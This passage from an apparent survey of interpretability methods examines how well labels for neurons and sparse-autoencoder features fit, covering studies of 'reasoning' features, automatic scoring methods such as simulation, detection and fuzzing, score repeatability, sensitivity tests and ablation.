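*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post, objects that the "code error" feature fires on many things that aren't errors in code, though it gives no figures. If a developer shut down an AI system whenever the feature fired, they would get too many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

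The objection is better documented for another of the paper's features, labelled "the Golden Gate Bridge". Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of its activations on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature). Strong activations scored well, but weak ones scored lower. The critic, reading the published chart by eye, estimates that the label describes fewer than 10 percent of the feature's activations, and that the text at a typical activation has nothing to do with the bridge.

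A commenter replied that activation strength matters, because removing small activations harms a model's predictions less than removing large ones. Templeton and colleagues likewise don't consider very weak activations especially meaningful. They give several possible reasons why the label fits weak activations less well: activation strength might reflect the model's confidence, the feature might respond weakly to related ideas such as other San Francisco landmarks, or the label might be slightly wrong.

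Both sides can be right, because the importance of weak activations depends on how the feature is used. Someone studying what a feature mostly contributes to the model can reasonably discount them, but an alarm based on the feature goes off for every activation above its threshold, even a weak one. The code-error label has survived some well-chosen near misses, but those tests don't show that it has high precision on ordinary text.

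### A hundred candidates for "reasoning"

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) present the broadest challenge to a class of labels in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, the conference version of the reasoning-feature study mentioned earlier. Other researchers had compared text in which a model works through a problem step by step with text in which it doesn't, and had labelled the features that differed most between the two "reasoning". But step-by-step text also contains more words like "wait", "but" and "let's".

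Ma and colleagues call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- It activates reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- It doesn't activate on other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning.
- Its activation stays about the same when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words or another style.

To find candidates, they sampled 1,000 passages from each of three sources and cut them to 64 tokens. One source was a set of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions (s1K), another was a set of general questions with written-out reasoning, and the third was ordinary text from The Pile. For each passage they recorded a feature's highest activation on any token. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread:

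$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the feature's average over the passages of one kind, and $s$ is the standard deviation pooled across both kinds. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the activations followed bell curves, a random reasoning passage would activate the feature more strongly than a random ordinary passage 56, 64 and 71 percent of the time at these three effect sizes, so even a large effect leaves a lot of overlap. The researchers kept the top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and dataset. In the main experiment, the average $d$ of each set of 100 ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

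The team next tested each feature with token injection. They listed the words and short phrases that activated it most in the reasoning text, then inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. Of the eight insertion methods, one put three tokens at the front, another scattered them, and others inserted pairs or triples of tokens, sometimes with the words that usually precede them. The team compared 500 passages with insertions and 500 without, again using Cohen's $d$, and classified each feature by the method with the largest effect.

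The main experiment covered seven combinations of model and layer, each with two reasoning datasets. These totals combine the results of all 14 configurations.

| Class | Effect of the best insertion | Candidates (of 1,400) |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 364 (26%) |

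The team put up to 20 context-dependent features per configuration through a harder test. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, each feature's top tokens and some of the passages that activated it, and asked for a hypothesis about what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning passages that fit the hypothesis, and versions of the top reasoning passages with the same meaning but different wording.

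A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive only if its activation exceeded half the feature's highest activation on the reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted as a false negative only if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early if it had three valid examples of each. It then gave a verdict on the feature.

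None of the 248 features in this test got the verdict "genuine". Gemini classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as confounds, meaning they tracked something that merely accompanies reasoning. The team got the same result when it repeated the procedure on 117 features from three other models.

The phrase "First, I need to" is a far better label than "reasoning" for one feature in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Google. The feature's top passages were plans for answering questions about AI, but it also fired strongly on passages in which someone first needs to core an apple, find a suitcase at the airport or catch their breath after running to the office. It did not fire when Gemini reworded the original plans to avoid the phrase.

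### Why an SAE might prefer "wait" to reasoning

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect such results. Training penalizes an SAE for activating features, which pushes it to represent each input with as few as possible. Suppose that reasoning text adds two components to a model's activations. One comes from a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and always points in the same direction. The other comes from the reasoning itself and is spread thinly over many directions, because people can phrase and arrange the same argument in many ways.

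If $x_i$ is the amount of activation along direction $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, the cheapest description uses

$$z_i = \operatorname{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

Every amount shrinks by $\lambda/2$, and any amount smaller than that becomes zero. Suppose the cue has size 1, the varied part has a typical total size of 1, and $\lambda/2$ is 0.2. The cue shrinks to 0.8, keeping 64 percent of its squared size. How much of the varied part survives depends on how many directions share it.

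| Directions that share the varied part | Share of its squared size that survives |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 100 | 1% |

With 100 directions, each holds about 0.1, so the penalty removes nearly all of them. The researchers prove that the surviving share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, and prove a related result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

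The argument is sound, but it assumes that the varied part of reasoning is random noise with no steady direction. If a model represented reasoning along one steady direction, the equation would preserve it just as it preserves "wait". The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that is spread out, without showing that reasoning is spread out. Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments, and note that it leaves out how real SAEs learn their directions.

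### Putting the reasoning study to the test

The idea that "reasoning" features are really word detectors fits some models much better than others. Ma and colleagues report that 45 to 90 percent of candidate features responded to a few inserted tokens. Their summary refers to 22 configurations, but that range covers only 14 of them, and the full range is 43 to 96 percent. Both ranges include small effects. If only medium and large effects are counted, the range for the 14 configurations falls to 29 to 75 percent. Four of the other eight configurations use two older models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and in these only 8 to 20 percent of candidates had a medium or large effect.

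Classifying each feature by the best of eight insertion methods sounds like a way to manufacture positive results, but chance can't explain much here. With 500 passages in each group, the random error in $d$ is about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{500}} \approx 0.063$$

A feature that didn't respond to the insertions at all could reach 0.2 only by chance, with a deviation of more than three standard errors. Even with eight attempts, fewer than 1 in 100 such features would do so. But because the rule takes the best of eight attempts, "token-driven" means only that some insertion can activate the feature, and other insertions of the same words may do little.

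A feature that responds to inserted words may also respond to something other than words. For layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, the researchers compare activations on ordinary text, ordinary text with insertions, and reasoning text. The median activations were 26, 69 and 144, so for a typical feature the insertions closed only about a third of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text. The averages were 417, 550 and 558, which make the insertions seem to account for nearly the whole gap, but a few features with huge activations dominate those averages. This configuration had the fewest responsive features on the mathematics dataset, and the gap might be smaller elsewhere.

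The quality of the counterexamples matters more, because Gemini both wrote and classified them. The activations are objective measurements, but whether a passage contains reasoning is a judgement, and some of Gemini's are debatable. In one supposedly non-reasoning passage, someone assembling a bookshelf looks for pre-drilled holes to determine which board goes at the bottom, which is a modest inference. Conversely, one paraphrase that was supposed to preserve the reasoning only states that surrounding information helps AI systems understand what users want.

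Other counterexamples are much better. One feature fired on passages about stocking a break room and filtering a water supply, but not on a paraphrase that correctly explained that subtraction gives the number of stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7. A judge could have sorted the good items from the bad without seeing the activations.

The study most needs a positive control, meaning a feature with a well-supported label that goes through the same procedure. None of its experiments includes one, so the result of 0 out of 248 could mean either that none of the features tracked reasoning or that the procedure rejects every feature.

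The Arabic-script feature would make a useful control. Inserting three Arabic words into an English passage would almost certainly activate it, so it would be classified as "token-driven" at the injection stage. That would be correct and consistent with the label, which is about tokens. The label would probably also survive the counterexample stage, because false positives are rare among the feature's strong activations, and the procedure uses a passage's highest activation on any token, so the feature's occasional failure to activate on "al-" wouldn't matter. If Gemini "refuted" the label anyway, the 248 verdicts would be much less convincing.

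The definition of a genuine feature is also strict. It requires a single feature to track reasoning through every change of wording, whereas even Arabic script turned out to need several features. Ma and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out features that respond to both a verbal cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that the model represents across many features. They also found their candidate features by comparing worked solutions with general web text, which differ in subject and format as well as in reasoning. Format features could easily fill the top of a ranking based on that comparison, leaving a reasoning feature too low to be selected.

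One result supports the study's conclusion without relying on Gemini's judgement. In the Gemma-3 models, the researchers compared the top 100 features from the mathematics dataset with the top 100 from the general questions. The lists shared between 11 and 32 features. This is more than chance would produce, which is fewer than one because each SAE has 16,384 features. But features that tracked reasoning in general should have appeared on both lists. The features' apparent meaning depended heavily on the choice of text, as it did for the neurons in BERT.

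The researchers also steered with three of the top features, and accuracy on two difficult question sets stayed the same or fell. One feature reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice science test from 37.9 to 13.6 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Adding twice the feature's maximum activation may simply have disrupted the model's answers, so the steering results add little evidence.

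The study makes a strong case that a large difference in activation between reasoning text and other text can't justify labeling a feature "reasoning", but a weaker case that no SAE feature in these models deserves that label.

### Abstract labels that can be checked

Concrete labels have an advantage in tests like these. Arabic script is defined by how the text looks, so nobody can write a passage that looks exactly like Arabic script but isn't, or one that is in Arabic script but doesn't look like it. For a reasoning label, a writer can easily produce counterexamples by expressing reasoning without its usual wording or using that wording without any reasoning.

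But a label can be abstract and still survive hard counterexamples. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fired on the name of a function called "bar" when they defined "bar" to add, but not when they defined it to multiply. The same happened when "bar" called another function that added or multiplied instead of doing the arithmetic itself.

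These are excellent minimal pairs. The name is the same each time, so the feature can't be a detector for the word "bar", and in the second pair the addition isn't written in the function's definition. The researchers also activated the feature on code that involved no addition, and the model behaved as if it had been asked to add. Addition is no more concrete than deduction, but it is much easier to check because anyone can read the code and see what a function does. This label has passed the kind of test that the "First, I need to" feature failed, though the evidence is again a few examples with no error rate.

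Another abstract property is whether a model "knows" a person or place, which researchers can check, at least roughly, by asking the model questions. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for a feature in the language model Qwen3.6-27B that separates known entities from unknown ones, following a 2024 study of a smaller model. The best single feature puts a random known entity and a random unknown one in the right order 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations reached 88.7 percent, but the margins of error overlap and Vicentino treats the two results as statistically indistinguishable.

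The feature carries information about familiarity, but it gets nearly one pair in five wrong. It might also be responding to common names rather than known entities, because famous names are usually made of words that the model has seen more often. A close near miss would combine a common first name and a common surname into the name of a person who doesn't exist. If the feature fired as strongly on such names as on famous ones, "common name" would be a better label than "known entity".

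Refusal features have much the same problem as reasoning features. Ma and colleagues point to earlier work in which SAE features predicted and influenced whether a model refused a request, but also correlated with specific refusal phrases. Good near misses would include a story in which a shop assistant politely says she can't help, to test whether the phrase is enough to activate the feature, and a real refusal with none of the usual apologies, to test whether the phrase is necessary.

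A deception label is even harder to test, because people who use it may disagree about what it covers. Templeton and colleagues found that many of their features respond both to instances of a concept and to abstract discussion of it. For example, a feature for security vulnerabilities can fire on vulnerable code and on an essay about vulnerable code. They also warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. If a "deception" feature fires while a model summarises a spy novel, the firing is correct under the label "text about deception" but a false positive under "the model is deceiving its user". An auditor has to choose between these labels before writing near misses.

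## How should the fit between a label and a unit be scored?

An auditor who has decided what a label covers can test it by hand, but an SAE may have a million features, so researchers want a score that a program can calculate for every label. Several popular scores are seriously flawed because they hardly change when a label becomes twice as broad as it should be.

### Simulation scoring

Many automatic scores derive from simulation scoring, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. That project used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Simulation scoring is based on the idea that a good label should let someone who has never seen the neuron predict its activations.

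Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most, and GPT-4 wrote a label. Another copy of GPT-4, called the simulator, then read the label and a set of test excerpts and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. If $a_i$ is the real activation at token $i$ and $s_i$ is the predicted one, the score is their correlation:

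$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages. A score of 1 means the two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means the label doesn't help predict the activations.

Most neurons rarely fire, so a small random sample of text may contain no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also calculated scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, known as top-and-random sampling. The vast majority of the 307,200 labels scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that they accounted for most of their neurons' top-activating behaviour.

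Huang and colleagues show how a wrong label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The test has ten excerpts, five from the top and five at random. The top five all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. It also predicts the random five correctly if none of them mentions either year. Only "2001" would reveal the mistake. If a share $p$ of all excerpts contains it, the chance of finding it among the random five is

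$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in 10,000 mentions 2001, the test will miss the error 1,999 times out of 2,000. But on a test with equal numbers of excerpts mentioning each year, the neuron's sensitivity would be only 0.5.

EleutherAI describes the same problem with its "stop" feature. A simulator given the label "the word 'stop'" will predict an activation on every "stop", but a top-and-random sample contains few uses of the word without "don't" or "won't" before it.

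### Auditing the best labels

To find out how often high-scoring labels contain such errors, Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and wrote a sentence using each one. Sensitivity is the share of these sentences on which the neuron fired. To measure precision, the researchers searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95 percent of them valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

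On average, sensitivity was 0.64, precision was 0.50 and the F1 score was 0.56. The labels contained real information, because pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of zero. But on average a label missed half of the text that made its neuron fire. One neuron labelled "color-related words" did not fire on "magenta" but fired in a sentence about a woman who opened her own bakery.

The F1 scores had a correlation of -0.1 with the original simulation scores, which gives no reason to trust a label that scored 0.95 more than one that scored 0.8. All 300 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, so the correlation doesn't show that simulation scores are useless for separating good labels from bad ones across all 307,200 neurons.

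The two methods also treat weak activations differently. The audit counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas a correlation depends mostly on strong ones. Some of the low precision may come from weak activations that barely affect a simulation score. Weak activations can't explain the low sensitivity, because the neurons did not fire on more than a third of the sentences that fitted their labels.

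Huang and colleagues also tried combining neurons with similar labels, using a linear probe to weight them. With 16 neurons, F1 rose to 0.73, only slightly above the 0.69 that a probe achieved with 16 random neurons.

### Testing the scores themselves

A label that is too broad or too narrow should score worse than the right label. Oikarinen and colleagues used this requirement to test 18 ways of scoring labels. The table adds a third measure, intersection over union, to their example of a neuron that fires only on pets.

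| Label | Precision | Sensitivity | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only intersection over union puts "pet" alone at the top. Researchers very often check a label by showing people a unit's top-activating inputs and asking whether the label fits, but this measures only precision, and only for the strongest activations.

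The researchers generalised the example into two tests. Each starts with a unit and the list of inputs that contain the correct concept. The missing-labels test deletes half of the list at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad. Both changes make the label worse, so the score should fall. They applied the tests to real units in vision and language models and to simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A scoring method passed if its score fell by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 percent of units in every test.

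Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The first two columns of figures below show how often seven of the scores decreased for real units.

| Score | Fell with half the labels missing | Fell with twice as many labels | Result on units of known function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
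| Sensitivity | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the label correctly predicts whether the unit fires. AUC is the chance that the label ranks a random input that makes the unit fire above a random input that doesn't, with ties counting as half. Both work reasonably well for common concepts but poorly for rare ones.

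Suppose a unit fires on 100 of a million inputs, and the right label covers exactly those 100. A label that also covers another 100 is twice as broad as it should be, but its accuracy is still 0.9999 and its AUC 0.99995, because the 100 mistakes are few compared with the 999,800 inputs that the label doesn't cover and the unit doesn't fire on. Even a label that covers no inputs would have an accuracy of 0.9999. By contrast, the broad label has an F1 of 0.67 and an intersection over union of 0.5, because neither measure counts those 999,800 inputs.

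Correlation also copes with rare concepts. If the unit either fires or doesn't, and both firing and the concept are rare, then

$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}$$

which gives 0.71 for the broad label. The formula also shows what top-and-random sampling does to the score. A sample made up of top-activating inputs and a few random ones contains almost no false negatives, so sensitivity looks close to 1 however broad the label is.

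The last column of the table comes from a different test, on units whose function is known in advance, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. The team scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. A perfect result is 1, and random scores give about 0. Correlation over all inputs did best, at 0.88, but fell to 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. Rank correlation on top-and-random samples, which Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues had used to score SAE features, got 0.34.

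Units in a final layer respond to classes that people defined, so they are easier to label than most SAE features. Random additions to a list are also unlike the mistakes labelers make, but replacing them with real broader categories gave almost identical results. The more important limitation is that the tests assess formulas, and no formula can make up for inputs missing from the sample. If 2001 never appears in a test set, the label "2000 and 2001" gets a perfect score on all five measures that passed.

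### Cheaper tests and their negatives

Simulation is expensive because the simulator must predict a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $219,000 by simulating activations one token at a time, but about $5,500 by detection. In detection, the model only has to predict whether an excerpt activates the feature. Researchers have since proposed several other tests that avoid simulation, and these differ greatly in their negatives, the inputs that should not count as a match.

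| Test | What the judge or the researcher checks | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Given the label, does this excerpt activate the feature? | Random excerpts on which it doesn't fire |
| Fuzzing | Given the label, are the right tokens marked? | Activating excerpts with the wrong tokens marked |
| Intruder detection | Which of these five excerpts doesn't belong? | One excerpt that activates other features but not this one |
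| Crowd ratings over the whole range | Is the concept in this image? | Images from the whole dataset, with likely matches over-represented |
| Generated text | Does the feature fire on new text like its examples? | None |
| Paraphrase | Does the feature still fire after rewording? | None |

In their main experiments, Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 activating excerpts, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. Labels that a model had written from top-activating excerpts alone were good at excluding text on which the feature didn't fire, but they often failed to cover its weaker activations. A test that used only strong activations would not have revealed this weakness.

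The negatives were still random, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-activating examples needs more work. EleutherAI had suggested in an earlier write-up taking negatives from features with similar directions, which would bring in more closely related text. The group's first attempt didn't properly account for features that fire on the same text, so they put the results in an appendix.

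Fuzzing tests how well a label identifies where in the text a feature fires. A label that names the right tokens but leaves out their context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so running both can show which part of a label is wrong. But when EleutherAI inspected its results, it found that the judging model had failed to identify wrongly marked excerpts, even though the marks were on random tokens. EleutherAI suggests more demanding edits, such as replacing an activating word with a synonym on which the feature doesn't fire.

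To see whether these scores match human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels described excerpts of text, on a scale from "not related to the text" to describing the activation of the tokens. Fuzzing agreed best with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. The ratings depend only on how well a label fits the excerpts shown, so a label can be rated highly even if it also fits text on which the feature doesn't fire.

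### Scores that change from one run to the next

A score for an individual label is useful only if repeating the test gives a similar answer. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation:

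$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in a single feature's score across repeated tests. A value near 1 means features keep their relative scores, and a value near 0 means the differences between them are mostly noise.

| Change to the procedure | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
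|---|---|---|---|
| New random draw of activating examples | -0.02 / -0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Different model writes the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Same label in different words | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

In each pair, the first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. When new examples were drawn, the ten features with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. This instability was not visible in the average scores, which stayed fairly steady while individual features' scores rose and fell.

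The ICC can also be low because the features hardly differ in quality. Either way, an auditor can't tell from one run which labels to trust. The instability also affects comparisons between types of SAE, because the choices of text, examples, labelling model and wording together explained more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did.

Fuzzing's poor result is surprising, given how well its scores agreed with human ratings. The two studies used different models and procedures, and agreement with human ratings in one doesn't guarantee stability in the other. But a score that changes when someone rewords a label without changing its meaning is a weak basis for accepting or rejecting that label.

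### Leaving out the label, or bringing in people

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test features without labels, which avoids the variation that comes from writing them. In their main test, a person or a language model sees four excerpts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the intruder. All four activating excerpts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves for 56 features of a small model and found the intruder 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. When the activating excerpts came from the top of the range, they found it 78 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

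Intruder detection tests whether a feature's examples resemble one another, but not whether any particular label is right. In the BERT study, the top sentences for random directions had patterns as often as those for neurons, so random directions might also do well at intruder detection and would make a good baseline.

A variant of the test is more informative about labels. All five excerpts activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different part of the feature's activation range than the other four. When four excerpts came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51 percent of the time. If each feature represented a single concept that was either present or absent, strong and weak examples should have been hard to tell apart. A label that fits one end of a feature's range may therefore not fit the other.

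Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the judge with a small embedding model, which checks whether activating excerpts lie closer to each other than to non-activating ones. This is very fast, but the results were close to chance except at the top of the range, probably because the model gives too little weight to the token on which the feature fires.

Human ratings are still common for vision models. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues argue in the 2026 conference paper *Beyond Top Activations* that existing crowd ratings are noisy and expensive, and usually cover only the most activating images. They instead ask people whether a concept is present in images from across the activation range, then correlate the answers with the activations. A rare concept may be absent from a random sample of 100 images, so they first use a vision model that needs little compute to estimate which images are likely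 to contain it. They choose more of those images and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards.

The first version of *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compared five labelling methods on 100 random neurons in each of two vision models. Two raters judged each of 90 images per label, and rating all 1,000 neuron-label pairs cost $720. The best method was the only one designed to explain a neuron's whole range of activations. Methods that looked only at high activations tended to produce labels that were too specific. The vision model's guesses ranked the methods in the same order as the human ratings, which suggests that a program can handle most comparisons of this kind. However, images chosen because the concept is likely to be present won't necessarily include near misses for every label.

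### Measuring sensitivity with new text

In the generated-text test from *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, GPT-4.1-mini reads 15 activating excerpts for each feature and writes ten similar ones. The score is the share of the generated excerpts on which the feature fires.

The researchers applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of the features they scored, 1,347 did very well on a standard test of interpretability, but 82 of these fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would fire on five or fewer texts about 3 percent of the time. It would fire on two or fewer less than once in 10,000 times, so chance can't explain the 23.

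The new texts might also have been poor imitations. To check, the researchers had people compare texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 percent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples. They gave the same rating to 83 percent of real activating texts, and nobody rated a text written for another feature as more than weakly related. These controls are strong evidence that the missed texts were real failures, at least for the features the study covered. The study left out rare features and those that no longer fired reliably when the researchers shortened their examples. For the largest SAEs, this excluded 79 percent of the features sampled.

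The method can also help show whether the label or the feature is at fault. If a feature fires on text that imitates its examples but not on text written to fit its label, the label is probably too broad. If it fires on neither, the feature may respond erratically. In early trials, adding automatically written labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers attribute this to labels that were too general. But the test has no negative examples, so a feature that fired on every text would get a perfect score.

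Sensitivity also varies with how researchers build the SAE. In the same study, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features on each input. They paraphrased text that activated a feature and checked whether the feature still fired. As they increased both $k$ and the number of features, the sensitivity of rarer features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common features stayed above 0.95.

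They then varied $k$ and the number of features separately. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of the rarer features from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the number of features made almost no difference. This seems to be because, with a larger $k$, the last feature above the cutoff is often only slightly ahead of the first one below it, so a small change in wording can swap them. Features closest to the cutoff stopped firing after 94.1 percent of paraphrases, compared with 0.6 percent for those furthest from it.

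This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which average sensitivity rose as more features were active at once. The studies differ in their SAEs, their test texts and whether they focus on all features or rarer ones, and neither shows which difference explains the conflicting results. Paraphrases also test only labels about meaning. A feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles should stop firing when someone replaces "Hates" with "Dislikes", so it would be wrong to count that as a failure.

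### Labels without examples

A label can come from a feature's direction instead of from examples that activate the feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds the direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model and trains the model's later layers to write a label for it. Labeling takes little compute once training is complete, and the method might avoid some errors that come from reading only the top examples.

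The scoring reintroduces those errors. The model learns from Neuronpedia labels, which a language model wrote from top-activating examples, and its score is the share of new features for which its label agrees with Neuronpedia's. The best version agreed on 52.3, 80.5 and 56.1 percent of features in three test sets. Without the extra training, the same model agreed on less than 3 percent, so it has clearly learned to extract information from the directions. But nobody compared the labels with activations on new text, and Meng and colleagues accept that agreement doesn't establish correctness. If Neuronpedia's label is too broad, copying it earns a higher score than correcting it.

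In one of the paper's examples, Neuronpedia describes a feature as responding to "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new model's label is "forever". The strongest activation in the activating examples always falls on "forever", so the new label may well be better. Testing a few sentences with "eternal" and "everlasting" would help to decide between the labels and would take almost no effort.

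Natural-language autoencoders can be scored without relying on older labels, by measuring how accurately the second model rebuilds the activations from the text. But this score covers the whole text, and one false sentence may hardly affect it. The two models could also develop a code that people can't read. Atkinson and Feucht mention a similar worry about simulation scoring. Bills and colleagues addressed that worry by checking that people preferred the labels with higher scores.

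In an informal experiment from May 2026 on 40 SAE features, labels written from the output of a natural-language autoencoder scored about as well as ordinary labels written from each feature's top five examples. But both kinds scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing, so either the labels or the tests were bad. Including a few features with well-supported labels would have shown which. Until someone does that on a larger scale, the result is too preliminary to count against either kind of label.

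### What to report

Combined scores such as F1 and correlation are useful for choosing between candidate labels, but they don't show whether a label is too broad or too narrow. A label that is too broad, with a precision of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5, has an F1 of 0.67, and so does a label that is too narrow, with a precision of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1. Researchers should therefore separately report precision on a representative sample, sensitivity, and performance on near misses.

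For precision, the sample should represent everything on which the unit fires. Suppose a feature labelled "Monday" fires on 10,000 tokens in a large body of text, strongly on 1,000 of them and weakly on the other 9,000. A tester reads 50 of each and finds that the label fits 48 of the strong ones and 20 of the weak ones. The strong activations alone give a precision of 0.96, and pooling the two groups gives 0.68. Weighting each group by its real size gives

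$$0.1 \times \tfrac{48}{50} + 0.9 \times \tfrac{20}{50} \approx 0.46$$

with a margin of error of about 0.12 either way. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the weak activations, so the tester should read more of those. The report should also state the threshold, because counting only strong activations would raise precision to 0.96 and probably lower sensitivity.

Measuring sensitivity requires inputs that contain the concept, whether or not the unit fires on them. The result depends on how the tester finds these inputs. A keyword search for "Monday" will miss "the day after Sunday", and a language model asked for sentences about Monday may write mostly about offices and alarm clocks. It is better to use both sources and report sensitivity separately for each. With 200 sentences and a sensitivity near 0.9, the margin of error is about 0.04.

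Near-miss results should stay out of both figures because the tester chose those inputs for their difficulty, so they don't represent ordinary text. Results for different kinds of near miss should also be reported separately. If the "Monday" feature fires on 1 of 40 sentences about other weekdays and on 19 of 20 about an app called Monday, the combined rate of one in three is far from the rate for either group. The separate counts show that the feature can tell Monday from other weekdays but not from the app.

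## What do ablation and other interventions add?

The scores in the previous section measure how well a label describes when a unit fires. A label could score perfectly on all of them even if nothing later in the network depended on the unit. To find out whether a model uses a unit, researchers change the unit's activation and see what happens to the output.

### Ways to change a unit

Suppose a unit is labeled "days of the week" and the prompt is "Today is Monday, so tomorrow is". If the model relies on this unit to complete the prompt, each intervention should have a predictable result.

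| Intervention | New value of the unit | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | The model is less sure of "Tuesday" |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a set of texts | The model is less sure of "Tuesday" |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another text | The model is less sure of "Tuesday" |
| Interchange intervention | Its value on "Today is Thursday, so tomorrow is" | The model answers "Friday" |
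| Steering | A high value, on a prompt that has nothing to do with days | The model starts writing about days |

The interchange intervention tests more than the label claims. A unit that fires equally on every day carries no information about which day it is, so swapping its value between two days would change nothing, even if the model used the unit to detect that a word is a day.

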